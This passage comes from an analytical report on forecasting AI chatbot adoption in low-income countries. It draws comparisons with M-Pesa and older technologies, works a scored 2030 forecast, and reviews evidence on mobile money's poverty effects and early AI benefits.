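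Comparing countries with similar incomes gives a rough check. Eight of the 16 had an income per head below $1,100 in 2013. Among these, mobile money grew rapidly in four of the five with light rules (Rwanda, Tanzania, Uganda and Zimbabwe, but not Burkina Faso) and in one of the three with heavy rules (Bangladesh, but not Haiti or Madagascar). Light rules still look helpful, but the gap is 47 percentage points (80 percent against 33 percent), down from 75 in the full table (88 percent against 13 percent), and it is based on only eight countries. Every country above $1,400 had heavy rules, and mobile money failed in all of them, so they can't be used to compare light rules with heavy ones.

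Nigeria shows why such comparisons are difficult. Around 2012 it had about as many bank branches per adult as Kenya, which suggests a similar need for mobile money, but Kenya had already had M-Pesa for five years. When Safaricom applied in 2006, 19 percent of Kenyans had bank accounts, compared with 30 percent of Nigerian adults in 2011, the year of Nigeria's first launch. Nigerians may have needed the service somewhat less, but the 70 percent of adults without an account were still a very large market to miss.

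Burkina Faso and Côte d'Ivoire have the same regional central bank, and so the same rules on electronic money, but mobile money took off years later in Burkina Faso. Light rules evidently allowed rapid growth but did not ensure it, and they were little help in predicting when it would start.

### Where AI needs permission

A company launching a general chatbot doesn't have to wait for anything like the central bank's letter. It can usually serve a user in Nairobi from computers abroad without a local licence, as most websites do, and it doesn't hold her money. Governments can still interrupt the service after launch. In 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and ChatGPT was unavailable there for about a month. Foreign export controls could also cut off access to a model, even where local rules allow it.

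Timing helps chatbots too. M-Pesa's opponents organised only after it had millions of customers, when closing it would have angered a large part of the electorate. General chatbots already have users in nearly every country, so a regulator requiring a licence now would be taking away something people use.

Permission matters more when an organisation uses AI for work that the state already regulates, such as treating patients, lending money or deciding who receives a benefit. Whether the organisation needs new permission depends heavily on how the service is designed. At Penda's clinics, the clinical officer can overrule the AI, so a trained person remains responsible for the patient. A tool that diagnosed and prescribed by itself would need new permission from a health regulator. Similarly, a lender needs no new permission to draft letters with AI, but it may run into rules on lending and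 automated decisions if it lets AI refuse loans.

Data protection law applies more widely, because it covers any organisation that sends personal records to a model abroad. Kenya's Data Protection Act of 2019 and Nigeria's of 2023 allow such transfers only under conditions such as adequate safeguards or the person's consent. They also give people some protection against important decisions made entirely by a machine. For certain purposes, including primary and secondary health care and basic education, Kenya's regulations of 2021 also require organisations to process the data in Kenya or keep at least one copy there. A clinic can therefore still use a foreign model if it meets the other conditions, but it has to pay for local storage and for someone who understands the rules. A large hospital group can afford this more easily than a village clinic.

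AI laws and strategies are at an earlier stage. Kenya launched a national strategy for 2025 to 2030 in March 2025, Nigeria published a draft strategy in August 2024, and Rwanda's cabinet approved a national AI policy in 2023. These documents set priorities for skills, data and computing, but don't themselves permit or forbid products. Members of parliament in Kenya and Nigeria have proposed AI bills, so a forecast covering several years should allow for new duties on companies.

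The World Bank found that only one of 25 low-income countries had published a national AI strategy. The lack of a strategy hardly affects a farmer using a chatbot, just as Kenya's lack of a payments law did not stop farmers from using M-Pesa. It is a better guide to governments' own use of AI, because a health ministry without a strategy may have no budget for AI, no official in charge of it and no agreed way to judge a supplier. The same shortage of staff would make it harder for a regulator to study an unfamiliar service, set limits and read monthly reports, as Kenya's central bank did with M-Pesa.

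### How far to move the forecast

Kenya's history also gives some idea of how long permission takes. Safaricom waited about six months for its letter. Zain's bank partner had waited more than three months when the central bank issued its statement, and approval for transfers from abroad took around two years. All three cases involve one regulator that wanted mobile money to succeed, so delays elsewhere are probably longer. The adjustments below are judgements based on these cases, not estimates from data on AI.

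| Use of AI | Who must agree | Adjustment to the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| General chatbot on a person's own phone | Usually nobody in the country | No delay; a few percent chance of a long block |
| Tool that advises a nurse, teacher or loan officer | The employer, within data protection law | Six months to a year |
| AI that treats patients or refuses loans by itself | A health or financial regulator | Two years or more, and a lower chance of starting at all |
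| AI in a government service | A ministry, and whoever controls its budget and data | Count from a signed contract, not from the model's release |

Regulation usually calls for only a small adjustment to a forecast of total AI use. Suppose a forecaster expects 12 percent of a country's adults to use AI in 2028, with 10 points from general chatbots and 2 from people who would use only a licensed health or lending service. If regulation keeps half of those services from opening in time, the total falls to 11 percent, while a forecast for the licensed services alone falls by half.

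Forecasters should make a larger adjustment when a rule keeps out the company best placed to offer a service. If a forecaster would otherwise give an AI lending service a 40 percent chance of catching on in a poor country, and the rules bar phone companies from running it, cutting the estimate to about 20 percent is reasonable. The comparison of poorer countries supports a reduction of about that size, whereas the full table would suggest almost certain failure. The forecaster should also check whether another kind of company could provide the same service, as happened with phone payments in India.

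Regulation should hardly change the forecast for Microsoft's Global South figure, because that figure mainly reflects visits to general AI sites. It matters much more for a forecast that half of Kenya's public clinics will use an AI tool by 2028. The forecaster should lower that forecast sharply if no ministry or county government has agreed to buy such a tool by mid-2027.

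## Working a forecast and checking it against other technologies

A general chatbot needs no agents and usually no permission, so a forecast of how many people in a poor country will use one depends mainly on how many are online and how fast they take it up. Mobile money is one guide to that speed, but a forecaster could equally compare AI with steam power, electricity, computers, mobile phones or the internet. These technologies spread at very different speeds, so the choice of comparison can affect the forecast more than anything else.

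### Late arrival and low use

A country can have little of a technology because it arrived late or because people use little of it. The economist Diego Comin and his co-authors measure the two separately. The adoption lag is the time between a technology's invention and its first use in a country. Intensity of use is how much the country uses the technology after that.

Suppose one country gets telephones 20 years after the leader and then follows the leader's path. Another gets them at the same time as the leader but never has more than half as many relative to the size of its economy. After 25 years, both countries are behind the leader. After a century, the first has nearly caught up, but the second still has only half as many telephones as the leader, relative to the size of its economy.

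Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, apply Comin's method to 31 technologies and 139 countries for the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency. For each technology in each country they fit a curve, which in simplified form is:

log of use = a + b × t + c × ln(t − τ − D)

Here t is the year, τ (tau) is the year of invention and D is the adoption lag. The last term rises steeply just after the technology arrives and then flattens. A longer lag moves the curve to the right, while a lower intensity reduces a, which lowers the curve permanently. The full version also accounts for the size of each country's economy.

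The researchers infer D from the bend in the curve, not from a record of the first telephone or tractor. If use is still climbing steeply, they conclude that the technology arrived recently. This sometimes produces impossible dates, so they discard any estimate that puts adoption more than ten years before the invention. They also discard estimates that are too imprecise, which leaves 57 percent of the 2,233 country-technology pairs.

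### The record of older technologies

The table gives some of their averages. Intensity is relative to advanced economies, converted from logarithms.

| Technology | Invented | Average adoption lag | Intensity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam and motor ships | 1788 | 119 years | 62% |
| Telephone | 1876 | 51 years | 28% |
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 years | 46% |
| Mobile phones | 1973 | 14 years | 43% |
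| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 years | 50% |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 years | 44% |
| 4G network coverage | 2009 | 2 years | 135% |

Fink and colleagues find that adoption lags fell from about 50 years for technologies invented before 1950 to 15 years for those invented after 2000, and that developing economies use technologies at 53 percent of the intensity of advanced ones. The direction of both findings is plausible, but neither number is safe to use directly in a forecast.

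The 15-year figure doesn't match the paper's own estimates. The sample's only technologies from after 2000 are 3G and 4G, whose lags average 7 and 2 years. Recent lags also look short partly because the data end in 2023. The longest lag they could show for 4G is 14 years, and countries that still lack a technology are left out of its average. The cutoff and these omissions explain some of the decline since the steamship, but not the whole fall from 119 years to 6.

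The 53 percent is probably too high. The average covers 1,275 pairs, including 347 from advanced economies, whose values average zero by construction. Leaving those out lowers the figure to about 43 percent. The method also adjusts for the size of the economy, so the figure isn't a ratio of use per person. A poor country with half the intensity would have much less than half as much of the technology per person.

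In the study, developing economies seem to be closing the intensity gap for technologies invented after 1990. Fink and colleagues call the figures for mobile networks compelling evidence of leapfrogging. But the study measures 2G, 3G and 4G by how many people live within reach of a signal. Most people in sub-Saharan Africa live within reach of mobile broadband, but most don't use the internet. For the internet, where the data measure use, intensity was 44 percent, no better than for electricity. WIPO's *Connect, adopt, absorb* concludes, by contrast, that digital technologies have spread faster than older ones but the gap in how intensively countries use them has widened.

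The World Bank makes a simpler comparison. It estimates that lower-income countries waited about 80 years for steam power, 40 for electricity and 20 for the internet, but that half of ChatGPT's traffic came from middle-income countries within six months of its release. The Bank's 20 years for the internet is hard to reconcile with the 6 years in the table, though the table's average comes from only 43 countries, some of them rich. More seriously, the Bank switches partway through the comparison from lower-income countries to middle-income ones, which include Brazil, India and Indonesia. The Bank estimates that low-income countries still made up less than 1 percent of ChatGPT's traffic in April 2025.

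Microsoft's *Understanding global AI diffusion* (2025) likewise says that AI has spread faster than the internet, the personal computer or the smartphone. This is true if we count everyone who has tried it, but people had to buy a machine or a connection to use those earlier technologies, and most people who try a chatbot already have both.

AI seems to have had almost no adoption lag. Fink and colleagues report that the United States accounted for more than 70 percent of ChatGPT's traffic at launch and about 25 percent a month later. Countries still differ in how many people use AI and how much they use it, and the record of older technologies is discouraging on this point. *Technology and Economic Development* (Acemoglu, Akcigit and Johnson, 2026) plots telegrams per person in 1900, telephone lines in 1950 and internet use in 2000 against national income, and richer countries had more of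 all three.

Their model helps explain why such gaps last. A country behind the frontier can improve quickly by copying, which is cheaper than inventing, so it doesn't fall ever further behind. But weak schools, poor management, scarce credit and technology designed for other conditions slow copying. In the long run, every country's technology improves at the same rate as the frontier, and each country stays the same proportion behind it. The model is about firms, so it applies only loosely to people using chatbots. Still, it gives forecasters a specific alternative to leapfrogging, in which poor countries' AI use grows in proportion to rich countries' use.

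Adoption lags also depend more on the technology than on the country. Fink and colleagues found that differences between technologies explained 58 percent of the variation in lags on their own, while differences between countries explained 28 percent. This is a reason to spend more effort on choosing the right technologies to compare than on the details of one country's past. Comin has since co-written a paper on lessons for AI in developing countries from the adoption of other advanced digital technologies. The World Bank lists it among the background papers for its 2026 report.

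### Testing the past cases on 2025 and 2026

Before using these technologies' growth rates to forecast 2030, we can test how well they would have predicted the recent past. Microsoft put the Global South's AI user share at 13.1 percent in the first half of 2025. Suppose a forecaster had known only that figure and extended it along a logistic curve, using an earlier technology's growth rate.

The ceiling in this test is 64 percent. Microsoft reports that 65.7 percent of people in the South are online, and 97 percent of them, the share of Kenyan households that eventually used M-Pesa, is about 64 percent of the population. The growth rates come from four past cases:

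- M-Pesa among Kenyan adults, which grew at about 1.0 a year.
- Mobile phones in Africa, which went from 7 to about 32 percent in the four years to 2008, a rate of 0.47.
- The internet in a poor country where, by assumption, 1 percent of people were online in 2000 and 39 percent are now. With a ceiling of 90 percent, roughly the share online in the Global North, the rate is 0.16.
- Mobile money across all developing economies, which grew at about 0.14.

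Each forecast runs from the middle of the first half of 2025 to the middle of the later period.

| Growth rate borrowed from | Second half of 2025 | First quarter of 2026 | Second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-Pesa in Kenya | 19.1% | 24.4% | 28.3% |
| Mobile phones in Africa | 15.7% | 17.9% | 19.4% |
| Internet in a poor country | 14.0% | 14.6% | 15.1% |
| Mobile money, all developing economies | 13.8% | 14.4% | 14.8% |
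| Microsoft's published figure | 14.1% | 15.4% | 16.2% |

The Kenyan curve predicts a rise of 15 percentage points by the second quarter of 2026, but the actual rise was 3.1. The published figures imply a growth rate of about 0.25, a quarter of M-Pesa's. That is still faster than the internet or the average mobile money market grew, so a forecast based on either would have underestimated how fast the South took up AI.

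A total for the whole South could hide fast countries, just as the world total for mobile money hid Kenya, but no country in Microsoft's ranking moved at Kenyan speed. The largest relative increases between the first half of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026 were South Korea's, at 43 percent, and Thailand's, at 36 percent. Thailand started from about 9 percent, and at M-Pesa's pace its share would have doubled. A stronger reason to suspect hidden leapfrogging is that Microsoft's data would miss much of any surge among people who own only a phone.

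The same figures can also show whether poor countries trail rich ones by a fixed time or by a fixed proportion. Assume that the North's share rose steadily from zero at ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 to 22.9 percent in the first half of 2025. It would have passed 13.1 percent, the South's share in the first half of 2025, around March 2024, which puts the South about a year behind. If the South had stayed a year behind, its share would have reached about 23 percent by the second quarter of 2026. If its share had stayed at the same proportion of the North's, it would have reached 16.5 percent. The published figure was 16.2 percent. Assuming a different path for the North's early growth would change the 23 percent estimate, but hardly by enough to make a fixed delay fit the published figure. So far, the South's use of AI has looked much more like a lasting gap than a simple delay.

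This test covers only a little over a year, and the fixed proportion had the advantage of using the North's actual figures for 2026. But the test is enough to replace the placeholder probability of 30 percent in the Microsoft question on whether the South will reach 25 percent in the second quarter of 2028. Adding points at the recent pace gives 21.7 percent by then, and the logistic curve with a growth rate of 0.25 gives about 23 percent. The share would pass 25 percent only if AI spread at close to the speed of mobile phones in Africa, so a probability of 20 percent seems about right.

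### Projecting both terms to 2030

This example forecasts an imaginary country's AI user share in the last quarter of 2030. In late 2026, 39 percent of the country's people are online and 23 percent of those use AI, so its AI user share is 9 percent. These figures are the 2025 averages for the 15 economies with the lowest internet use. People who reach AI only through ordinary phone calls or text messages don't count as users, since Microsoft can't observe them.

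The connected share is easier to project because internet use has a long record. In 2025, 36 percent of Africans were online, compared with 92 percent of Europeans. WIPO names affordability as the main barrier to high-speed internet, smartphones and mobile internet in developing economies. If the country went from 1 percent in 2000 to 39 percent now, it gained about 1.5 points a year on average, and at that pace it would reach 45 percent by late 2030. But use of a new technology usually grows fastest midway through its adoption, and the logistic curve from the previous test gives about 54 percent. Fifty percent is a compromise between the two.

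The low value, 43 percent, allows for gains of only one point a year if phones and data stay expensive. The high value, 58 percent, could happen if smartphones became much cheaper, but it would require gains of nearly 5 points a year, more than the fitted curve reaches even at its steepest.

There is little past data on the share of connected people who use AI, so its range has to be wider. Across the South, dividing Microsoft's figures for AI use by the 65.7 percent of people who are online gives 19.9 percent in the first half of 2025 and 24.7 percent in the second quarter of 2026, a gain of about 4.2 points a year. Four more years at that pace would take the imaginary country from 23 to 40 percent, which is the middle value of the range.

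The low value is 28 percent, because early enthusiasm can fade, as it did among the teachers in Sierra Leone, and owners of free chatbots may start to charge for them. The high value is 55 percent, which is roughly the share of internet users who now use AI in the keenest European countries. Ireland, France and Norway were all approaching 50 percent of working-age people in the second quarter of 2026, according to 凤凰网, and about nine in ten people in the Global North are online. A lack of digital skills makes it hard to go much higher. According to Microsoft's figures, 48.2 percent of people in the Global South have basic digital skills, or 73 percent of those online. If the country had the same ratio, use of 55 percent would mean that three in four people with such skills used AI.

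Multiplying the two shares gives nine possible outcomes.

| Connected share | 28% of them use AI | 40% use AI | 55% use AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 43% | 12.0% | 17.2% | 23.7% |
| 50% | 14.0% | **20.0%** | 27.5% |
| 58% | 16.2% | 23.2% | 31.9% |

The middle forecast is 20 percent, more than double the present share but below the 23.1 percent that South Africa had reached in early 2026, according to IT-Online.

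The forecast is more sensitive to use among connected people than to the number of connected people. Going from the low to the high connected share adds 6 points, while going from low to high use adds 13.5, with the other term held at its middle value in each case. Poor connections may still be what holds these countries back today. If everyone in the country were online and 23 percent of them used AI, the share of the population using it would be 23 percent instead of 9. But connections usually spread slowly enough to forecast within a few points over four years, whereas nobody knows how useful a chatbot will be to these internet users in 2030.

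The two terms are also related, because a surge of new internet users would tend to lower the average rate of AI use among people online. If 50 percent of the population is online in 2030, more than a fifth of them will have come online since 2026. If these newcomers are half as likely to use AI as the people already online, 45 percent of the earlier group would have to use it for the average to be 40 percent. The country is therefore less likely to end up in the bottom right corner of the table than the ranges alone suggest.

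### Comparing the result with earlier curves

The middle forecast is a forecaster's own construction and relies on a short run of AI data, so it needs an outside view, which the past cases from the test provide.

If AI use in the country grew as M-Pesa did among Kenyan adults, from 9 percent toward a ceiling of 97 percent, its AI user share would reach 82 percent by late 2030. If only half its people are online by then, a third of the population would have to be using AI without a connection. Lowering the ceiling to 97 percent of the half who are online reduces the 2030 share to 45 percent, which is possible but still more than twice the middle forecast.

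Network effects and agents paid on commission drove M-Pesa's rapid growth, and a general chatbot mostly lacks both. People would also have to start asking a chatbot questions, whereas many Kenyans were already sending money home before M-Pesa launched.

Applying the internet's growth rate with the same ceiling gives a forecast of 15 percent. AI adoption should probably be higher than that, because each new internet user had to get a device and a data plan, which the people in this forecast already have. But the internet had many uses that required little reading or writing, such as music, photographs and video, and today's chatbots are mostly less useful for these.

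Mobile phones are the most encouraging of the older technologies, and applying their growth rate gives a forecast of 29 percent. They also had a strong network effect and met an obvious need, but they show that Africans can take up a device they have to pay for much faster than they took up landlines or the internet. The last forecast assumes that the country's AI use stays at its present proportion of the North's. If the North continues to gain 5.2 percentage points a year, its use will rise from about 31 percent in late 2026 to 52 percent in late 2030, and the country's will rise from 9 to 15 percent.

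A forecaster has to decide how much weight to give each comparison. The weights below are judgements, and writing them down lets other people change them.

| Basis of the forecast | AI user share in late 2030 | Weight | Main reason for the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two projected terms | 20% | 40% | Uses the country's own position and recent AI data |
| Mobile phones in Africa | 29% | 15% | Similar starting level, but too fast in the test |
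| Internet in a poor country | 15% | 15% | Same obstacles, but slightly too slow in the test |
| Fixed proportion of the North | 15% | 15% | Closest in the test, but depends on a guess about the North |
| Mobile money, all developing economies | 14% | 10% | The typical record, but needed agents and permission |
| M-Pesa in Kenya | 45% | 5% | Has happened once at this speed, but far too fast in the test |

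The weighted average is 20.5 percent. It is close to the middle forecast because the fast and slow comparisons roughly cancel out.

Optimists and doubters would also choose different weights. Someone convinced that AI will leapfrog might give M-Pesa, mobile phones and the two terms 30 percent each and the internet 10 percent, and would forecast about 30 percent. A doubter might drop M-Pesa and mobile phones, give the two terms and the internet 30 percent each, and split the remaining 40 percent equally between the other two, for a forecast of about 16 percent. Both can accept every number in the middle column and still be 14 points apart, because they disagree about which past cases AI resembles.

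### An interval and a way to settle it

A single figure doesn't show how wrong the forecast might be. To get a range from the table, we can assume that the outcome under each comparison follows a bell curve centred on its forecast, with a standard deviation of a quarter of that forecast. Under the internet comparison, the outcome would have a two in three chance of falling between about 11 and 19 percent. Combining the six curves according to their weights gives a median of 18.5 percent and an 80 percent interval from 12 to 32 percent.

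The median is lower than the average because M-Pesa and mobile phones pull the average up. The country is more likely to finish below 20.5 percent than above it, but if the forecast is badly wrong, it will probably be too low.

That interval is almost certainly too narrow. The standard deviations are guesses, and Kahneman and Tversky's evidence is that people's ranges usually miss far more often than they expect. Nobody who drew up such a range in 2022 would have had much idea what a chatbot could do four years later. Widening it to between 10 and 35 percent is a modest allowance for this. The forecast can then be stated in a form that somebody can score:

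> Microsoft's first published AI user share for this country in the fourth quarter of 2030 has an 80 percent chance of falling between 10.0 and 35.0 percent, and a 25 percent chance of being 25.0 percent or higher.

A forecaster would replace "this country" with a real one that has its own estimate, such as Pakistan. Tanzania wouldn't work, because Microsoft pools it with its neighbours. Microsoft's *AI Adoption in 2026* page links to the latest edition of the report, and Microsoft released the data behind its report for the first quarter of 2026 as a file. Such a file should settle the forecast if there is one, since news reports have already disagreed about the United Arab Emirates. The forecast should also name the method in use when it was made, in case Microsoft changes its formula before 2030. The *AI Diffusion Technical Report* (2025) sets out that method for 147 economies.

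### Evidence that should change the forecast

The forecaster can start checking the forecast before 2031. By late 2027, adoption in the country would be 18.5 percent on the M-Pesa curve and 13 percent on the mobile phone curve. It would be about 11.4 percent on the two projected terms and between 10 and 10.5 percent on all three slow comparisons. One year of data would therefore be enough to recognise adoption as fast as M-Pesa's in Kenya, but not to distinguish the internet's path from that of average mobile money.

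Bayes' rule shows how far to move the weights. Multiply each weight by how likely the new figure would be if that comparison were the right one, then divide by the total so that the weights again add up to 100 percent. If the comparisons' predictions for late 2027 have a standard error of 1.5 points, a simple measure of this likelihood is:

likelihood = exp(−½ × (miss / 1.5)²)

Here the miss is the difference between the new figure and the prediction, in percentage points. The original weighted average of 20.5 percent would change as follows.

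| AI user share in late 2027 | Revised average for late 2030 |
|---|---|
| 10.5% | 18% |
| 14% | 24% |
| 16% | 33% |

A disappointing year would change the forecast only slightly, because most of the weight is already on comparisons with slow growth. A share of 16 percent would change it a lot, because only mobile phones and M-Pesa would have come close to that figure, and their combined weight would rise to about 90 percent.

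Other evidence may come sooner than Microsoft's figures, and the most important is probably better performance in a country's main language, since it could raise use suddenly. According to Microsoft, ChatGPT use surged in South Korea with the release of GPT-5, which was substantially better in Korean, and the country's share then rose by about 5 points in the second half of 2025. By the second quarter of 2026 it had reached 40.6 percent, from about 26 percent a year earlier. Japan and Thailand also grew quickly. Microsoft thinks better Asian-language models helped, but it hasn't shown that they caused the increase, and all three countries had far better connections than the imaginary country. If a leading model became as good in Hausa or Amharic as GPT-5 was in Korean, and use among connected speakers then rose by several points within half a year, a forecaster should move the middle value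 for use from 40 towards 55 percent.

Phone prices and data plans affect the other term. A cut in handset taxes, or a phone company including a free chatbot in its cheapest bundle, would justify raising the forecast before any new users appear in the statistics. A new charge for a popular free chatbot would justify lowering it. Short internet outages deserve less attention. Faults in four undersea cables caused major outages in ten African countries in March 2024, but an outage of a few days hardly affects how many people use AI at some point in a quarter.

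A good national survey should count for more than any of these signs. If it found that 20 percent of adults had used AI in the past month while Microsoft's estimate was still 10 percent, that would be strong evidence of growth among people who own only a phone. The forecast of Microsoft's figure should rise only a little, because the company's method might keep missing these users. A separate forecast of how many people actually use AI should move most of the way to the survey's result.

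## Separating adoption from economic gain

A forecast that a fifth of a country's adults will use AI in 2030 could be correct even if AI makes them no better off. Forecasting the benefit requires evidence that compares people who have the technology with similar people who don't. In Kenya, for example, accepting M-Pesa payments increased businesses' access to digital credit by 50 percent and made their sales steadier, but did not directly change their revenue or profits, according to a keynote lecture by Suri.

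### Protection in bad times

M-Pesa's best-supported benefit is that it helps families through a crisis. In a 2014 paper, Jack and Suri examined how much a household's consumption changed after a shock such as a lost job or a failed harvest. They compared each household with itself across two survey rounds, because users were richer and better educated than non-users and comparing the two groups directly would have been misleading. They tested whether a shock reduced consumption less if the household used M-Pesa, allowing for the effects of education and other observed characteristics on how well a household coped.

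A shock cut consumption by about 7 percent among households that didn't use mobile money and had no detectable effect among those that did. After a shock, users were about 13 percentage points more likely to receive money from family or friends, and they received it from more people. Over six months, this money equalled 6 to 10 percent of a year's consumption. It was sent 200 kilometres on average, a trip that would have cost about $5 by bus. The protection was clearest among the poorest 60 percent of households, probably because the richest could already cope.

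Illness had a similar effect. In the 2023 review, Jack, Suri and their co-authors report that after a health shock, total consumption rose about 12 percent among users and fell about 3 percent among non-users. Both groups spent more on medical care, but non-users paid for it by cutting other spending, apparently including their children's education.

These gains are a form of insurance. If a household suffers a shock one year in four, avoiding a 7 percent fall in consumption each time raises its average consumption by less than 2 percent, and the relatives who send the money have less to spend. The transfer is still valuable, because $10 matters more to a family that has just lost its harvest than to a son with a steady wage. But national income need not rise, so this result gives little support to a forecast of faster growth.

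Alinaghi (2019), in *Risk sharing and transaction costs*, re-analysed the data with independently written code and confirmed the main results, with only minor differences. The results also held when Alinaghi matched users with similar non-users. Jack and Suri had also used an older survey to show that places that later gained many agents were no better at sharing risk before M-Pesa existed. Alinaghi could not confirm this important check because the data and code for it were unobtainable.

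### The estimate of 194,000 households

Suri and Jack (2016), in *The long-run poverty and gender impacts of mobile money*, asked whether M-Pesa also reduced poverty. By 2014 almost every household used it, so few non-users were left for comparison. They therefore studied access, measured by the increase in the number of agents within one kilometre of a household between 2008 and 2010. Within each administrative area, they compared consumption and poverty in 2014 among households that had gained different numbers of nearby agents.

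This method works only if agents did not open where people were about to become richer anyway. Suri and Jack argue that Safaricom was overwhelmed by applications and, outside Nairobi, knew little about the applicants' locations, so it could hardly have favoured promising neighbourhoods. Growth in agents was also largely unrelated to households' characteristics in 2008. Gubbins, in *A close look at the long-term impacts of mobile money study*, points out one exception, a correlation with the use of bank accounts. Shopkeepers also chose whether to apply, and those with better-off customers had more reason to.

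Suri and Jack started with 3,000 households and had 1,608 left in 2014, after dropping Nairobi, where many people had moved, and losing touch with 35 percent of the households elsewhere. The table shows the estimated effect of one additional agent nearby. Extreme poverty here means living on less than $1.25 a day.

| Outcome | All households | Households headed by women |
|---|---|---|
| Consumption per person in 2014 | +1.2% | +3.1% |
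| Growth in consumption per person, 2008 to 2014 | No detectable effect | +1.4 points |
| Share in extreme poverty in 2014 | −0.7 points | −1.5 points |

The average household gained 4.7 agents. At 0.7 percentage points per agent, that gives a fall in extreme poverty of about 3.3 percentage points. Suri and Jack applied this to all Kenyan households except those in the north and Nairobi and a further 17 percent, which they excluded to allow for families lost from the survey. They estimated that 194,000 households, or 2 percent of Kenyan households, had moved out of extreme poverty, which implies that about 5.9 million households remained after the exclusions. By the same method, they estimated that 185,000 women had moved into business or retail as their main occupation.

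Suri and Jack describe 194,000 as a minimum, but sampling error alone gives a 95 percent range of roughly 85,000 to 300,000. The estimate may also be too high because the survey oversampled places with many agents. Gubbins notes that 64.5 percent of the original households were urban, more than double the national share. The average Kenyan household therefore probably gained fewer than 4.7 agents, and if it gained half that number, the estimate would fall to 97,000.

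The consumption growth figures are another reason for caution. Where the number of agents grew, consumption rose faster in households headed by women and, if anything, more slowly in those headed by men. Gubbins suggests that households headed by men may have been sending money to those headed by women, which would reduce poverty without making the country richer. The estimate also includes the effects of savings and loan services later offered through M-Pesa. The paper's closing claim that mobile money "causes" economic development therefore goes well beyond its evidence, although a real reduction in poverty among households headed by women is still likely.

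### The critics' case

*Is fin-tech the new panacea for poverty alleviation and local development?* (Bateman, Duvendack and Loubere, 2019) makes six objections to the study, some much stronger than others.

Critics object that Suri and Jack's study ignores business failure, although almost 46 percent of small Kenyan businesses close within a year of opening. This objection is weak because the study measured household consumption in 2014, which would have been lower if a household's business had already failed.

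Their objection about displacement is more serious. A woman who opens a stall may take customers from a neighbour who already had one. If she gains $1 a day and the neighbour loses $1, the village is no richer. But if the neighbour lived further from the new agents, the study would attribute the $2 difference between them to M-Pesa. Neither side has estimated how often this happened.

The critics also say the study leaves out growing debt among M-Pesa users. Debt can make consumption a misleading measure of economic gain for a while, because spending borrowed money counts as consumption.

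A fourth objection is that much of M-Pesa's profit goes abroad. Vodafone owned 40 percent of Safaricom, the Kenyan government owned 35 percent, and other investors, mainly foreign, owned the remaining 25 percent. This affects who gained most from M-Pesa, but it hardly changes the poverty estimate, which reflects what households could consume after paying the fees.

Bateman and colleagues also argue that fast transfers help only people whose relatives have money to send. Suri and Jack accept that transfers may explain the higher consumption. But in their earlier paper they found the clearest protection among poorer households, so this help was not confined to wealthy families.

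The critics' last objection is to the method. Households that gained few agents served as a control group, so the critics are wrong that the study had none. But they are right that agents may have opened where people were already wealthier instead of making them wealthier, and comparing households within the same area only partly addresses this. They also consider the remaining sample small. It is somewhat reassuring that Suri and Jack report effects at least as large in areas where they lost fewer households from the sample.

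Bateman and colleagues also suggest that Suri and Jack may have skewed the work to please their funders, who included the Gates Foundation. Their evidence is little more than the funding itself, and the same foundation helped pay for Alinaghi's replication.

Suri and Jack do not appear to have published a direct reply. George Nyabuga of the University of Nairobi answered an earlier article by Bateman in *Why criticism of fintechs' role in war on poverty is totally misplaced* (Business Daily). He argued that the study had passed peer review and that nobody had produced a serious study to contradict it, but neither point addresses the objection about displacement. In an earlier exchange with other critics, Jack and Suri (2012) said the data did not support the idea that M-Pesa was leaving the poor behind or hurting them.

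### Trials in other countries

Researchers can avoid the dispute over where agents open by assigning mobile money to places at random. Batista and Vicente (2023), in *Is Mobile Money Changing Rural Africa?*, did this in villages in Mozambique that had never had the service. When floods hit in 2013, households in villages with mobile money maintained their consumption better and reported less hunger, because migrants sent more money home. This supports Jack and Suri's main finding with a stronger design. The service also led more people to leave the villages, and those who stayed farmed and invested less. Local harvests alone would therefore have made mobile money look like a failure, even though the villagers were better off.

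A trial in northern Uganda was less encouraging, finding little effect and few transactions. *The Impact of Mobile Money on Poor Rural Households* (Wieser, Bruhn and colleagues, 2019) compared 329 areas randomly chosen to receive an agent in 2017 with 329 others. An earlier summary, which Bruhn and Wieser (2019) posted in a trial registry, was much more positive. It reported that in more remote areas the agents raised non-farm self-employment from 3.4 to 6.4 percent and cut the share of households with very low food security from 62.9 to 47.2 percent. An early version by Wieser and colleagues covered only 168 areas with a new agent and 163 without. The larger analysis seems to have replaced that version and deserves more weight, although the 2023 review still cites the positive figures.

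Uganda also shows how much the method can matter. Munyegera and Matsumoto, in *Mobile Money, Remittances and Rural Household Welfare* (2014), followed 907 rural households between 2009 and 2012 and linked mobile money use to 69 percent higher consumption per person. They studied people who had chosen to use the service, while the trial measured the effect of an agent opening nearby, so the results need not match. But 69 percent is far too much to attribute to cheaper transfers. Families who were already doing well were probably more likely to sign up.

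Households in a flood-prone area of Bangladesh that received World Food Programme payments by mobile money were 36 percent less likely to go a day without eating, according to the review by Jack, Suri and their co-authors. This is stronger evidence for emergency cash than for mobile money, since the same sum in banknotes might have helped just as much if it had arrived in time.

### What people have gained from AI

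The evidence on AI is much thinner, but some studies measure more than use. One of the most encouraging studies is of Rori, a mathematics tutor in Ghana that works by text message on basic phones. According to the World Bank's 2026 report on AI, pupils gained nearly a full year of learning from two half-hour sessions a week over eight months, at a cost of about $5 per pupil.

That is a large gain from roughly 35 hours of practice, but a year of learning amounts to less where schools teach children little. Most people would also practise far less than twice a week without a timetable. The teachers in Sierra Leone used their chatbot lightly, so a forecaster can't assume that ordinary users would gain as much as Rori's pupils did.

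In an experiment in Kenya, an AI assistant on WhatsApp advised small business owners on managing stock, answering customers and marketing. The World Bank reports that it helped only businesses that were already performing well, whose owners were better at choosing and applying the advice. A survey of AI use would also have counted the businesses that did not benefit as adopters. Gains have also been hard to achieve with human advice. Mousa cites an experiment in which free, hands-on consulting raised productivity at Indian textile firms by 17 percent, but only slowly, and most firms never adopted the freely available practices on their own.

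In China, the biggest gains from AI also went to firms that were already highly productive. M-Pesa's protection was clearest among poorer households, so AI's benefits may not be spread in the same way. A plausible explanation is that a shopkeeper has to tell good AI advice from bad, while a family needs no special skill to spend a transfer.

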